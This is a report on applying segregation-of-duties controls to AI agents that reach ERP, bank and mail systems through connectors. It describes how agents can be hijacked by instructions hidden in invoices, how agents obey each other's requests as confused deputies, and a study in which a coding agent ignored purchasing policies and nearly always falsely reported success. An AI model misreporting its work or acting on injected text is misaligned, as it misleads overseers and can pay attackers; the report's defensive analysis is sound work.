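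*Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) examined 1,360 MCP servers for three types of tool that could together leak private data. It found tools that take in outside content on 121 servers, tools that access private data on 149, and tools that send data over a network on 89. Only two servers had all three types. An agent would therefore nearly always need tools from several servers to complete the set, and a review of one server at a time would miss the combination. The study concerns data leaks, but the same reasoning applies when one connector lets an agent create suppliers and another lets it pay them.

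*MCP Poses Security Risks* reports a 36% chance of an exploitable configuration with two servers, 52% with three, over 71% with five and nearly 92% with ten. Most of this rise could come from having more servers that might each be weak, rather than from dangerous interactions between them. If each server independently had a 20% chance of being exploitable by itself, the chances would be 36%, 49%, 67% and 89%.

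### New tools on an existing connector

An agent can gain rights without a new connector or a change to any account. Microsoft's first MCP server for its Dynamics 365 ERP applications had 13 tools for specific business functions. Microsoft is retiring that version during 2026, and its replacement lets an agent open forms, fill in fields and choose actions, much as an employee would. This makes millions of functions available according to Microsoft's documentation, or hundreds of thousands according to its announcement. Either way, the list of tools no longer limits the agent much, and its effective rights are close to everything the account and token allow.

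Suppose an agent's account can both enter invoices and release payments, but its connector has no tool for payments. The ruleset reports a conflict, and the company dismisses it because the agent cannot pay anyone. The company then switches to a connector that lets the agent open the payment form. The ruleset reports the same conflict as before, but the reason for dismissing it no longer applies. Since nobody changed a role, there may be no event to prompt another review.

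Suppliers can also add tools to a connector after a company has approved it. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) reports that almost all host applications, the programs in which agents run, automatically enable new tools that servers add. The study counted more than 90 tools on GitHub's official server. A company that approved a finance connector for its invoice tools could later find a payment tool there as well.

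Published descriptions do not reliably show what tools can do. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) examined agent skills, which are packages of instructions and code for particular tasks. Among skills that declared any capabilities, it found that understatement was more common than overstatement, whereas earlier studies of phone apps and browser extensions had found that developers requested more permissions than they needed. A phone enforces an app's list of permissions, so an app does not work if its developer leaves out one it needs. The equivalent field for a skill restricts nothing, so the skill still works when the list is incomplete. A reviewer who copied these declarations into T would therefore list too few capabilities more often than too many.

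### Approval by email and other rights outside the ruleset

Many companies let managers approve invoices by replying to an email. Suppose a manager connects an agent to a mailbox so that it can summarise messages. *MCP-38* lists email summarisers that can also send or delete messages without confirmation as a common case of excessive permissions. Such an agent could reply "approved" to the workflow tool, which would record the reply as the manager's approval. The agent has no account in the workflow tool and no entitlement called "approve invoices" in any system.

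If the invoice agent in the four-connector example had this mailbox connector instead of the workflow connector, it could still perform all four duties. However, a joint check of the portal, ERP system, bank and mailbox would report three conflicts instead of six, because no function in the ruleset includes sending email as a way to approve an invoice. If the company added it, the new entry would cause few false alarms among managers, who already have the right to approve, but it would also flag human assistants who can send mail from a manager's address.

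A shared folder can create a similar problem. If the bank platform collects payment files from the folder, an agent that can edit files there can change an account number after someone has approved the payment. The ERP ruleset tests who can create the file, and the bank's own controls test who can release it. Permission to edit the file is probably set in a general office system that neither check covers.

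Browser tools are harder to describe in a ruleset because an agent that controls a browser can use any website where the employee has signed in, and nobody can list its actions in advance. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) classified public MCP tools as either narrow, such as a tool for one company's API, or general, such as a tool that controls a browser or a computer. General tools made up 14% of published tools but 45% of downloads. For an agent with a browser tool, it is safest to assume that T includes everything the signed-in employee can do.

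### Measurements of excess permissions

To measure a program's excess permissions, a researcher needs to know which permissions it has and which it requires. The required permissions are harder to determine, and studies have estimated them in different ways.

In *Lost in Permissions*, Longo, Verna and colleagues (2026) collected data on more than 8,000 apps for Microsoft 365, but only 1,069 had both a usable description and a list of permissions. The researchers grouped these by purpose and used three algorithms to look for permissions that were unusual within each group. All three algorithms flagged 139 apps, or 13%. The researchers examined eight of the flagged apps by hand and judged the permissions of six to be excessive or hard to justify. One was Vacation Tracker, an app for managing leave, which could change every employee's calendar and had permission to change mailbox settings.

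The 13% is a rate of unusual permissions, not excessive ones. One of the eight apps stood out because it used only narrow permissions for individual teams, which few other apps do. The method also misses an excessive permission if most apps in a group request it, as with notification apps that can read Teams conversations. The figure covers third-party apps in general, with or without an agent.

Watching an app work gives more direct evidence. *OAuthHub* (2026) tested 11 apps, chosen at random from a set of 62 on Google's marketplace, by using their main features with test accounts and recording the observable data traffic. Canvas, a teaching platform, requested full access to Google Drive but read files only when a student submitted an assignment.

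The largest gap between granted and required permissions comes from software that does not involve agents. *Permissions on the Loose* (2026) covers 789 serverless applications, which are programs that a cloud provider runs on demand. Developers had granted them 538,390 permissions in total, about 284 times the 1,896 that an analysis of the code found they required. But only 47.7% of the applications had more permissions than they needed, and much of the total comes from wildcards, single entries that grant every permission of some kind. Code analysis can identify the permissions a fixed program needs, but not those a general-purpose agent needs, because the agent's needs depend on the next request.

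The available counts for MCP servers mostly measure exposure. Li and colleagues scanned the code of 2,562 servers from one online marketplace, without running it. They found sensitive network operations in 1,438 servers (56%), system operations such as starting other programs in 1,237 (48%), and file operations in 613 (24%). These figures indicate how many servers a reviewer would have to examine closely, not how many have more access than they need, since a web-search tool, for example, needs the network.

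In Stein's study of 177,436 public tools created between November 2024 and February 2026, the share of usage that went to tools for taking action, rather than reading or analysing, rose from 27% to 65% over that period. Stein estimated usage from downloads, which were available for 3,854 of the 19,388 servers. Business management, finance and customer service accounted for 18% of the tools but only about 5% of server downloads. One of the widely downloaded servers connects agents to Odoo, an ERP product. The true share for finance may be higher, because the data omit connectors that people switch on inside a chatbot, which many office workers presumably use.

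All of these studies count permissions or tools one at a time. The invoice agent's access would look modest by that measure, because it has only four rights to change anything and its job uses all four. A company could therefore remove every unnecessary permission from the agent and still have all six conflicts.

### Several agents that each pass review

The company in the example could instead give each of the four rights to a separate agent. A check with perfect account linking would then find no conflict. But splitting the agent helps only if the separate agents cannot get each other to act.

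*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes what can happen otherwise under the name "confused deputy failure". An agent without a permission sends a request to an agent that has it, and the receiving agent treats the request as a legitimate instruction. Language models are especially prone to this because developers generally do not train them to question the authority of whoever gives them instructions. If agent h will carry out a set of actions D(h) whenever agent g asks, then g's effective rights are really

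E′(g) = E(g) ∪ D(h)

If a payment agent pays whatever the invoice agent sends it, the invoice agent effectively has the right to pay. Agents can similarly approve their own requests by routing them through each other, according to an analysis quoted in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026).

*AuthorityLens* (2026) distinguishes adding agents from increasing the number that must act together. If the payment agent compares each invoice with the order and the delivery record, and refuses to pay when they differ, a false invoice has to get past two agents. If the payment agent reads only the invoice agent's summary, the company still has only one check on the invoice.

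D(h) can be hard to establish when the agents come from different suppliers. Xiong and colleagues explain that under the Agent2Agent protocol, an agent publishes its capabilities but does not have to reveal its tools or plans. A company may have to test what the other agent will do on request, and test again when the supplier updates that agent.

In the commission case from Acciarri and Sullivan, each deal that the Salesforce agent closed triggered work by the Oracle, SAP and Workday agents. No agent had to use another's access rights, and no person reviewed the economics of the whole transaction. The 87 deals with commissions above the margin were discovered only when someone analysed margins by hand. The company is unnamed, and the account may be illustrative.

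The mechanism is still plausible. For example, a company might sell a project for $100,000 and pay a 10% commission of $10,000. If the outside services later cost $92,000, the margin is $8,000 and the company loses $2,000 after commission, even though each agent acted correctly on the information in its own system.

A ruleset could have flagged this chain if the company had treated the four agents as one party and had a rule against both closing deals and changing commissions. That rule is obvious for salespeople, because it stops them from raising their own pay. An agent earns no commission, so a reviewer might well have waived the conflict. Even a reviewer who took it seriously and checked each commission by hand would have approved the $10,000 if the $92,000 bill had not yet arrived. To prevent the loss, the company would have had to hold the commission until it knew the costs, and an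 access rule cannot express that condition.

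## Evidence on whether conflicting rights lead to loss

The invoice agent with four connectors may always have paid suppliers correctly, even though it has six conflicting pairs of rights. An access-risk report can show that these conflicts exist, but not that the agent ever used both rights in a pair or that the company lost money as a result. Each of these three claims needs different evidence, as the example of the clerk with the invented cleaning company shows.

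| Claim | Evidence needed | In the clerk's case |
|---|---|---|
| The conflict exists | Access rights | The clerk's account can change suppliers and release payments |
| The clerk used it | Records of what the account did | The clerk created the supplier and released a payment to it |
| It caused a loss | An investigation of the payment, and a judgement about what a second person would have done | Nobody cleaned anything, and a colleague who maintained the supplier records would probably have asked who the supplier was |

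The claim that conflicting rights lead to loss is the hardest to establish. Suppose a clerk with a toxic combination of rights, including the payment right, takes bribes from a real cleaning company that overcharges. The clerk uses the combination to get the inflated invoices paid, and the employer loses money. But if a colleague had held the payment right instead, that colleague would probably have paid the same invoices, so the combination probably did not cause the loss.

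### How often people use conflicting rights

*The lessons learned from did-do analytics on SAP*, an article in the Dutch IT auditing magazine *Compact*, distinguishes "can-do" analysis, which examines users' rights, from "did-do" analysis, which examines what users did. The easiest source for did-do analysis is SAP's log of the transactions each user opened, but it is weak evidence. SAP usually keeps this log for only two or three months, and it includes transactions that users opened by accident or out of curiosity. Some transactions let users both view and change data, and the log does not show which they did.

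Business documents are better evidence, because an invoice records who entered it and who approved it. A broad test looks for users who have both entered and approved invoices, even if never the same invoice, while a narrow test looks only for users who did both on the same one. Compact still recommends starting with the broad test when removing access, since someone who has done both jobs on different documents can often do both on one.

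The narrow test takes a lot of work. In SAP, checking for one conflict, between maintaining suppliers and maintaining their invoices, takes eight tests, because the user may have created or changed the supplier, created or changed the invoice, and worked in either the logistics or the finance module (2 × 2 × 2). A test of January's data would also miss a clerk who changed a supplier's bank account in November and entered the invoice in January. Compact suggests including at least three months of earlier changes to supplier records, or even the whole previous year.

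Such tests can change how serious a finding looks. In Compact's illustration, 2,000 users can create both a purchase order and an invoice, which any auditor would report, but only one has created both, for a few documents. These numbers are invented, so they don't show how often people use conflicting rights. Compact also advises adding up the money involved, since a thousand breaches worth €1,000 in total matter less than one breach worth €1 million.

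Handler and Preslmayr (2023), in *Case Study*, describe an audit at the City of Vienna that used process mining, in which software reconstructs the steps of a process from system logs. The city required two people to release any order above €20,000. Fluxicon's *Case Study* (2023), another part of the same series, reports one exception. Two people had released the order, but one of them was not authorised to release an order of that value, so the exception was not a case of one person doing two jobs.

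To calculate a violation rate, an auditor would need the number of orders above €20,000 as well as the one exception. To calculate what share of conflicting rights people use, the auditor would also need the number of employees who could have broken the rule. The Vienna auditors also found that staff had not consistently recorded their invoice checks, so the data could not show whether an unrecorded check had been made.

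In *Process Mining of Event Logs*, Chiu and Jans (2019) used process mining to test a complete log for SoD violations and concluded that the method could help auditors identify employees involved in several violations. A violation does not necessarily mean a loss, and Compact points out that the company granted the access and may even have trained the employee to do both jobs.

Many organisations may never check how people use their access rights. Government of Canada auditors found that staff had properly completed the annual review of sensitive SAP rights and corrected errors where necessary, but that nobody was monitoring the transactions people carried out with those rights. An organisation in this position knows who could misuse conflicting rights, but not whether anyone has.

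Did-do analysis is harder to interpret for software than for staff. Compact reports that communication and system accounts, such as SAP's workflow account WF-BATCH, cause many of the conflicts that such tests find in use. When WF-BATCH is the name on both documents, two employees may have done the work in another application that passes its results to SAP, or one agent may have done both steps. Only the other application's records can show which happened, so a company that wants to know whether its agents use conflicting rights should keep those records for as long as it keeps the invoices.

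Compact also argues that a conflict between distant steps, such as requesting a purchase and paying for it, is less likely to cause harm because other people carry out checks in between. That is reasonable for employees, but it fails for the invoice agent, which performs most of the intermediate steps itself.

### Fraud by employees

The largest set of data on fraud by employees comes from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for investigators. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. Two of its categories match the schemes described at the start of this report. The invented cleaning company is a billing scheme, in which someone gets their employer to pay a false, inflated or personal invoice. Diverting a real supplier's electronic payment to one's own account is payment tampering, which ACFE groups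 with cheque fraud.

| Type of fraud | Cases | Share of all cases | Median loss | Median duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | 508 | 21% | $90,000 | 14 months |
| Cheque and payment tampering | 243 | 10% | $114,000 | 13 months |
| All occupational fraud | 2,402 | 100% | $104,000 | 12 months |

At least half of the billing frauds in ACFE's data lasted longer than a year, long enough for an annual access review to take place during the fraud. The data cannot show whether the victims held such reviews, or whether a review found the conflict and somebody accepted it.

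Survey respondents also named the main weakness that had contributed to each fraud. The most common was a lack of internal controls (33% of cases), followed by someone overriding an existing control (19%) and a lack of management review (18%). A lack of internal controls could mean that one person had conflicting rights, but it could also mean, for example, that nobody counted the stock. Where someone overrode a control, the company may have formally divided the duties properly.

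ACFE's survey does not estimate how much a company saves by separating duties. It compares losses at organisations with and without 18 anti-fraud controls, but segregation of duties is not one of them and appears only in a checklist at the back. The closest one it covers is management review, which companies often use as a mitigating control. The median loss was $84,000 with management review and $186,000 without it, and the median fraud lasted 10 months rather than 18. With proactive data monitoring, the median loss was $70,000, compared with $150,000 without it.

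Something other than the controls may explain these gaps. Organisation size probably explains little of the difference. Small organisations do have fewer controls (41% of those with under 100 employees had management review, against 79% of the rest), but their median loss was $126,000, close to the $100,000 to $123,000 in the larger size groups. A more likely explanation is that well-run companies have many controls at once, which makes it hard to credit any single one.

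The kinds of fraud found in different departments suggest that people commit fraud through the processes they can reach, as segregation of duties assumes. In ACFE's data, cheque or payment tampering occurred in 27% of cases with perpetrators in accounting and 23% in finance, compared with 7% in sales and 4% in operations. In purchasing, where staff choose suppliers, 83% of cases involved corruption. But a department is only a rough proxy for access rights, and ACFE did not record whether the perpetrator held conflicting access rights.

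The way ACFE collected its cases limits what they can show. It asked each examiner about the largest fraud they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025, so the medians probably overstate the typical loss. Only 2,402 of 10,276 responses were usable. More importantly, the data include only frauds that somebody discovered, so they don't capture the main benefit of dividing duties, which is deterring people from attempting fraud.

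Collusion is the known weak point of segregation of duties, and 49% of the cases had more than one perpetrator. The median loss was $55,000 with one perpetrator, $125,000 with two and $324,000 with three or more. ACFE's definition of collusion includes an employee working with an outsider, such as a bidder for a contract, who may contribute no access rights, so the 49% cannot be read as the share of cases in which divided duties would have failed.

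The survey covers only people, but its data on tips are also relevant to agents. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, and employees supplied 55% of those tips, so roughly a quarter of the cases came to light through employees. If an agent takes over the work of three clerks, fewer people see the invoices, and the company might lose some of this informal detection even if its formal controls stay the same.

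### A coding agent in a live ERP system

Experiments with agents can measure errors directly, because the researcher knows the correct result. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran, 2026) tested a coding agent in Odoo, an ERP product. A coding agent writes and runs its own programs instead of choosing from a fixed set of tools. The researchers built a fictional company with products, suppliers, price lists and delivery times, and gave the agent a command line, database credentials and brief examples of five of Odoo's data models. The agent had to explore the system to work out the rest.

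The study tested two models from 2025, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 20 scenarios of increasing difficulty. In one example, a customer needs 40 office chairs within seven days for at most $12,000, and another needs 30 within ten days for at most $9,000. The agent has to allocate stock and create manufacturing orders as needed, keep a gross margin of at least 25%, minimise procurement costs and leave the list price unchanged. Both budgets come to $300 a chair. At that price, a 25% margin means each chair can cost the company at most $225.

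After each run, a separate program compared the database with the correct end state to check whether the agent had met the constraints, found the cheapest solution, linked the documents properly and followed the written policies. On ten easy scenarios, such as choosing the cheapest supplier or generating invoices, the agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 reliably scored above 80%. As the researchers added constraints, the agent at first found workable but needlessly expensive solutions, and in the hardest scenarios it stopped meeting the constraints.

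A second person might have caught some of the failures. One policy allowed orders only from American suppliers. Odoo stores each supplier's country, but the agent's program searched the supplier's name for words such as "American" or "Northern". It would have accepted a foreign company called American Chairs and rejected an Ohio supplier whose name contained no such word. In other runs, the agent retrieved margin or delivery rules correctly and then ignored them.

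The agent almost always reported success, whether or not it had succeeded. Ivanov and colleagues attribute this to the feedback it received. Odoo returned an error when the agent misspelled a field name, but not when it broke a purchasing policy, so a program that ran without errors looked like a completed task. Newer models are considerably more capable, so the scores are probably a poor guide to agents in use at the end of 2026. However, the ERP system would still not return an error when a better model broke a purchasing policy.

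This experiment measures task performance, not SoD violations. The agent worked across sales, purchasing and manufacturing with one set of credentials, much as an over-privileged service account would, but the researchers did not compare it with agents with divided duties. Such a comparison would be fairly easy to set up. In one group of runs, a single agent would choose the supplier and confirm the order. In the other, a second agent or a person would have to confirm the order without seeing the first agent's summary. The difference in wrong orders would estimate how many errors the separation prevents.

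### Whether an agent needs a motive

A manager might object that conflicting rights are the wrong thing to worry about in an agent, because segregation of duties exists to stop theft and an agent has nothing to gain from stealing. The fraud literature partly supports this. *A framework for separation of duties in an SAP R/3 environment*, which concerns an older SAP system, describes the practice's main aim as reducing opportunities for fraud. ACFE teaches investigators to look for three conditions, known as the fraud triangle: opportunity, pressure (such as debts, which an agent does not have) and rationalisation ("I'll pay it back").

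The objection is right that a company cannot estimate losses from its agents by multiplying their number by ACFE's figures for the rate or cost of employee fraud, because every case in the survey involves a person who enriched themselves at their employer's expense. But segregation of duties addresses opportunity, one of the three elements of the fraud triangle. It limits what anyone can do with their access, whatever their reasons, and an agent's access can cost a company money in several ways without any motive on the agent's part.

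The plainest is error, which ISACA's *Implementing Segregation of Duties* names alongside fraud as something that divided duties should guard against. A company can estimate the value of a second check on errors with a simple formula:

expected loss = n × q × (1 − d) × L

Here n is the number of payments, q is the share that contain an error, d is the share of those errors that a check catches in time, and L is the average loss from an error that gets through. Suppose an agent handles 20,000 payments a year and makes an error in 0.1% of them, and each error that gets through loses the company $4,000. Without a check, the expected loss is $80,000 a year. If a colleague catches three-quarters of the errors, the loss falls to $20,000. If the same agent does the checking and repeats its own misreading, d may be close to zero.

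An agent can also conceal a problem without a motive. In 89% of ACFE's cases, the perpetrator tried to hide the fraud. As far as anyone can tell, the agent in Odoo did not try to hide anything, but its false reports of success would have had much the same effect on a manager who relied on them.

An AI agent has no motive of its own to commit fraud, but outsiders who do can manipulate it. An agent that processes invoices reads text written by people the company does not control, and a language model may treat a sentence in a document as an instruction. The attacker then needs no account in the ERP system. Conflicting rights probably have little effect on whether such an attack succeeds, but they have a large effect on the resulting loss. If the agent can only enter invoices, a successful attack produces a false invoice that a person may still reject. If it can also change bank details and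 release payments, it may pay the attacker before anyone checks.

The person who directs an agent can also misuse it. For example, a clerk who maintains suppliers could misuse an agent that has a stored credential for releasing payments. A model might decline an openly fraudulent instruction, but the clerk can ask it to add a supplier on Monday and to pay that supplier's invoice the following week, and neither request looks unusual. ACFE's figures are relevant to this case because the fraud is an ordinary billing scheme by an employee, and the only new element is that the clerk gets the second access right through the agent.

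These routes are plausible, but the six cyber agencies' account of a hijacked procurement agent is hypothetical, and the commission losses that the PwC consultants describe happened at an unnamed company where no single agent held conflicting access. When an agent pays the wrong bank account, an investigator should establish which user account and credential the agent used for each step, who or what supplied the wrong details, and whether a separate party would have had a realistic chance to stop the payment. If the agent only released a payment that two employees had already approved with the wrong bank details, the agent's toxic combination did not cause the loss.

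The motive objection should still influence which conflicts a company addresses first. Suppose an agent moves money between the company's own bank accounts on a fixed schedule, reads no outside documents and takes no requests from staff. If nobody can easily change its instructions, error is the main risk, and a daily reconciliation may be enough. Another agent might have the same pair of rights but also read suppliers' emails and take requests from forty clerks. That agent is exposed to all of the risks above, although an access-risk report would show the same conflict for both.

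## Adding agents to the ruleset

Before a company can decide which of its agents' conflicts matter, it has to test each agent as a party in its own right. SafePaaS's *Governing AI Access in SAP Landscapes* bases its procedure on the way companies handle staff who join, change jobs and leave. An agent with several connectors also needs account linking and cross-system rules, which gives seven steps:

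1. List every agent with its connectors, accounts and tokens.
2. Map each of its tools to the functions in the ruleset.
3. Calculate its effective rights.
4. Link its accounts to each other, and record who owns it and who can call it.
5. Test the combined rights against cross-system rules.
6. Remove rights, split the agent or adopt a mitigating control.
7. Repeat the test when a tool, token, account or connector changes.

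SafePaaS applies its version to an agent that compares deliveries with purchase orders in S/4HANA and proposes goods receipts but cannot post them. The agent gets a technical user with a role designed for it, and the company blocks that role for staff. If the warehouse later wants the agent to post low-value receipts, somebody has to submit a new request, design a second role with limits on value and plant, and run the test again. This works well for a new agent with one job, but an agent that already runs on a borrowed service account with four connectors is harder to test.

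### Finding agents and their accounts

IBsolution, an SAP consultancy, recommends a registry that records each agent's purpose, connected systems, authorisations and the people responsible for it. A segregation-of-duties test also needs each token's scopes and the account that each stored credential belongs to.

SafePaaS lists the technical users, service accounts and bots in each SAP product. This account search misses agents with delegated access, because they work through employees' accounts, and it may not reveal which programs share a service account. A second search should look for the agents themselves. SailPoint's *The definitive identity security solution built to protect, govern, and empower* (2026) describes sensors on computers and in browsers that look for hidden agents, credentials and MCP servers. The first things worth investigating are mismatches between the two lists, such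 as an account that no known program uses or an agent whose account is missing from the access-data feeds.

Many companies probably have a lot of searching to do. In a 2026 survey reported by SAPinsider, 71% of security chiefs said AI had access to platforms such as SAP and Salesforce, but only 16% said this access was effectively controlled. Saviynt, which published the survey, sells software for controlling such access.

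A company can keep its list of agents current by requiring registration before an agent gets an account. In SAP's design, an architect registers a new agent in LeanIX Agent Hub, a catalogue of agents, and can then start the process that creates its identity. Developers can bypass this step by reusing an existing account. *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account* (Bradshaw, 2026) describes a hypothetical purchasing agent whose developers, short of time, give it an existing service account with broad permissions. Because they don't request a new account, there is no request to trigger a check.

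### Mapping tools to functions

A narrow tool is easy to map. If it calls one service that posts invoices, it belongs to the function for entering invoices, and the administrator only has to check that the function lists that service.

A ruleset can also cover fixed workflows by mapping each one to the functions it performs, though the mapping is valid only until somebody edits the workflow. Dotson (2026), in *SAP advances its autonomous enterprise push with smarter, governed Joule agents*, reports that SAP will let agents trigger workflows in n8n, an automation product that follows prescribed steps in a set order. An agent that can start such a workflow can trigger every function in it, even though the workflow is exposed to it as a single tool. A workflow that creates a supplier and then pays it therefore contains a complete toxic combination.

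Mapping each tool to a single function doesn't work for general-purpose tools. An agent with a browser or a command line can perform any function that the account behind the tool allows, so a single function understates the agent's access. Mapping the tool to every function in the ruleset overstates it. With 20 functions, the agent would appear to hold all 190 possible pairs, and the report would look the same for every agent with a browser.

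It is better to ignore the tool and use the rights of the account and token. If the account can perform only three of the 20 functions, the agent holds at most three pairs of functions. This works for a command line or a form tool with its own restricted account. A browser in which an employee has signed in to a dozen systems has no such limit, so the practical remedy is to give the agent a separate browser profile with separate accounts.

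Tools with indirect effects need a mapping too, such as the mailbox tool that can approve invoices by reply.

### Calculating rights and linking accounts

A company can calculate an agent's effective rights exactly, connector by connector, and load them into its access-risk tool as if the agent were an ordinary user. In Oracle's tool, it could do this with a user-defined access-data feed. But the calculation goes out of date when a supplier adds a tool to a connector.

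It is safer to test everything the accounts allow, and to use tool and token limits only to explain why a reported conflict is harmless. If a conflict is harmless because a connector has no payment tool, the administrator should record that reason and name the connector. When the connector changes, somebody can then find every dismissal that depended on it.

SailPoint and other suppliers promote just-in-time access, in which an agent receives a right for one task and loses it afterwards. This reduces what a thief could do with a stolen credential, but an overnight risk analysis may find that the agent has no rights. The company therefore has to test every right the agent can obtain.

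Oracle Access Governance now shows whether it has matched each account to an identity, according to DBTA's *Oracle Access Governance Strengthens Identity Protections*. Unmatched accounts are a good place to look for agents.

### Removing duties or splitting the agent

The agent with four connectors can create suppliers, enter invoices, approve them and release payments, and all six pairs of duties conflict. Each duty that employees take over removes some of these conflicts:

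| Duties that employees take over | Conflicts if one agent does the rest | Fewest agents that leave no conflict |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 4 |
| Release payments | 3 | 3 |
| Release payments and approve invoices | 1 | 2 |
| Release payments, approve invoices and create suppliers | 0 | 1 |

The employees need separate duties too, since one person who approves invoices and releases payments would have a conflict of their own.

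To clear all six conflicts without employees, the company needs four agents, one for each duty, because any two of the duties conflict. In general, the number of agents needed is the smallest number of groups the duties can be divided into with no conflicting pair in the same group. Finding this number is a graph colouring problem, in which each duty is a point, a line joins each conflicting pair, and points joined by a line must have different colours. Each colour represents one agent.

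The answer depends on which pairs conflict, and not only on how many do. Suppose the company decides that one party may both create suppliers and approve invoices, and that one party may both enter invoices and release payments. Four conflicts remain, and two agents are enough:

- Agent 1 creates suppliers and approves invoices.
- Agent 2 enters invoices and releases payments.

If the company instead allowed an agent to combine the supplier duty with either entering invoices or releasing payments, four conflicts would again remain, but it would need three agents because entering, approving and paying would still all conflict with each other. A company that drops a rule to use fewer agents should also check what protection is left. In the two-agent design, Agent 2 can misread an invoice amount and pay it unless Agent 1 compares the invoice with the order.

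Some SAP risks, such as P086, arise only when three functions are combined. For these risks, a group may contain two of the functions, and moving the third to another agent is enough to break the combination.

The separate agents must also be independent of each other in practice. In this example, the original agent already has a separate account in each system, so splitting it into four agents requires no new accounts. Each agent does need its own credentials, which the other agents cannot read. If the payment agent pays whatever the invoice agent requests, or if one developer can rewrite both agents' instructions, one party still controls both duties.

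IBsolution gives a simpler example of splitting, in which one agent searches a product catalogue and another places orders. This usefully prevents the search agent from ordering anything by accident, but it is an example of limiting access to what a task requires. Reading a catalogue and ordering from it are not normally a toxic combination, and the ordering agent can still place a wrong order. A better split for SoD would have one agent place the order and another confirm delivery.

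### Testing an agent with its owner and callers

A test of the agent alone uses its effective rights, E(g). It finds all six conflicts in the four-connector example. It misses the clerk who maintains suppliers and can tell an agent with a stored credential to release payments. To find that conflict, the company has to test the clerk and the agent together:

R(u) ∪ C(u, g)

Here R(u) is the set of rights that caller u holds, and C(u, g) is the set of actions that u can get agent g to perform. Using all of E(g) instead of C(u, g) is easier, but it adds false alarms.

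Suppose forty clerks can call an agent that releases payments. Six of them maintain suppliers, twelve enter invoices and the other twenty-two only read reports. A test of the agent alone finds no conflicts. If the test adds all of the agent's rights to each clerk's, it flags the eighteen clerks who maintain suppliers or enter invoices. These conflicts are real if the agent pays on any clerk's request, but they are false alarms if clerks can only ask whether a payment has gone out.

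Owners need more care than callers because companies use "owner" for different jobs. SafePaaS gives its goods-receipt agent a business owner, such as the head of logistics, and a technical owner, such as the person who leads the SAP platform. The head of logistics may approve the agent's access once a year but have no way to direct the agent. If the technical owner can change the agent's instructions, that person can probably get it to use every right it has, and should be tested with all of E(g).

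| Test | What it misses | False alarms it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | A caller or owner who supplies the other half of a conflict | None from other people's rights |
| Agent with each caller in turn | A developer who never calls the agent but can change its instructions | Callers who cannot trigger the agent's sensitive actions |
| Agent with its owner | Other callers | Owners who answer for the agent but cannot direct it |
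| Agent with its owner and all callers as one party | Outsiders with no account, such as people who email the agent | Employees whose duties the company has properly separated |

The last test is of little use because it reports a conflict whenever one caller enters invoices and another approves them, even when the agent has no rights at all. The first three tests complement each other. The company should run the second separately for each caller.

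An ordinary ruleset can approximate the caller test. If employees need a role to start the payment agent, the administrator can add that role to the function for releasing payments. The ruleset will then report anyone who can both maintain suppliers and start the agent, even if nothing links the person's account to the agent's. This fails if employees reach the agent through a shared mailbox or an open chat channel, because no role then shows who can start it.

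Adding the role to a function is unnecessary if the agent uses only delegated access, because calling the agent gives the user no new rights. Adding it would flag people for access they already had, or for access the agent could not use on their behalf. Okta's *Govern access to AI agents* describes an agent of this kind, which is linked to an app and can act only for a user who is signed in to that app.

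Saviynt calls the right to use an agent "inbound access" and the agent's own rights "outbound access", and its software governs both. A reviewer who checked the two separately would still miss the conflict between the clerk's own rights and those of the payment agent the clerk can use.

### What suppliers offer in late 2026

Products for finding and registering agents are more mature than products for testing them for conflicting access rights. Several suppliers describe planned features alongside available ones. For example, Saviynt's *Secure Every AI Agent. Scale Your Business With Confidence* describes both a working agent registry and Zuma for Apps, which "will govern" what agents do in business applications.

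| Supplier | Available | Planned or still arriving |
|---|---|---|
| SAP | A directory that stores agents beside people and gives each an ID for linking accounts | A check between an agent and its tools, due in the second half of 2026 |
| Okta | Access requests and reviews for apps linked to agents | Okta's permission tracking on Amazon's cloud for developers, other software and agents |
| SailPoint | Agent discovery, ownership rules and a switch that disables an agent, since August 2026 | Automated detection and repair of risky access |
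| Saviynt | A registry, ownership records and a map of the paths from each agent to applications and data | Zuma for Apps |

Saviynt's map could help with the third step of the procedure, since it traces what an agent can reach. It does not by itself show which of the agent's access rights conflict.

SailPoint announced a new SoD engine in October. FinWave Japan's *SailPoint、自律型アイデンティティセキュリティとIdentityIQ 9.0を発表* (2026) reported that the engine blocks a conflicting combination of rights when somebody requests access, and also compares the request with others awaiting approval. The second check is valuable for connectors. If one team requests the supplier portal on Monday and another requests the bank platform on Tuesday, a test against existing rights could pass both. However, FinWave Japan lists the engine under Human Fabric, SailPoint's product for human identities, and does not mention agents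 among the parties it tests. SailPoint began releasing the wider set of features in October, with some due in the fourth quarter of its 2027 financial year.

Oracle makes broader claims. On its product page for Risk Management and Compliance, Oracle says the software helps ensure that companies authorise, certify and continuously monitor access by nonhuman accounts, and that it detects both potential and actual SoD violations. A company could use the software for an agent with an account in Fusion, but Oracle does not explain on the page how the software would combine that account with the agent's accounts in other systems.

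Much of Oracle's other recent work uses AI to help reviewers, which is different from reviewing AI. Oracle's *Agentic AI App* describes a Security Command Center, added in release 26C, that summarises access risks and lists the five users with the most violations. An agent with six serious conflicts would not appear in that list if five employees had seven each. The AI agents described in Oracle's *Access Governance Features* suggest bundles of permissions to administrators. The same product has "access guardrails" that test for toxic combinations before access is granted. Oracle says a company can set them to block high-risk access and flag low-risk cases for review.

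*SAP GRC for SAP S/4HANA Cloud Private Edition* (Maeder, 2025) describes two planned Access Control features that could be parts of a solution. The first would use SAP's identity directory as a data source. Since the directory also holds agents, this could bring them into the risk analysis without a separate list. The second would simulate a ruleset change before an administrator uploads it. This would help with mapping, because the administrator could see how many employees a new entry would flag. The planned AI features for Access Control help people request and review access, but do not test agents.

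SafePaaS makes the most direct claim, telling customers to include AI roles and technical users in their SoD rules and saying that its own cross-system rules cover S/4HANA, Ariba, Concur and SuccessFactors. SAP's marketplace page for Saviynt advertises conflict detection across applications and protection for AI identities, but as separate features. Neither vendor's claims show how well its product detects a conflict created by an agent's combined access through several accounts.

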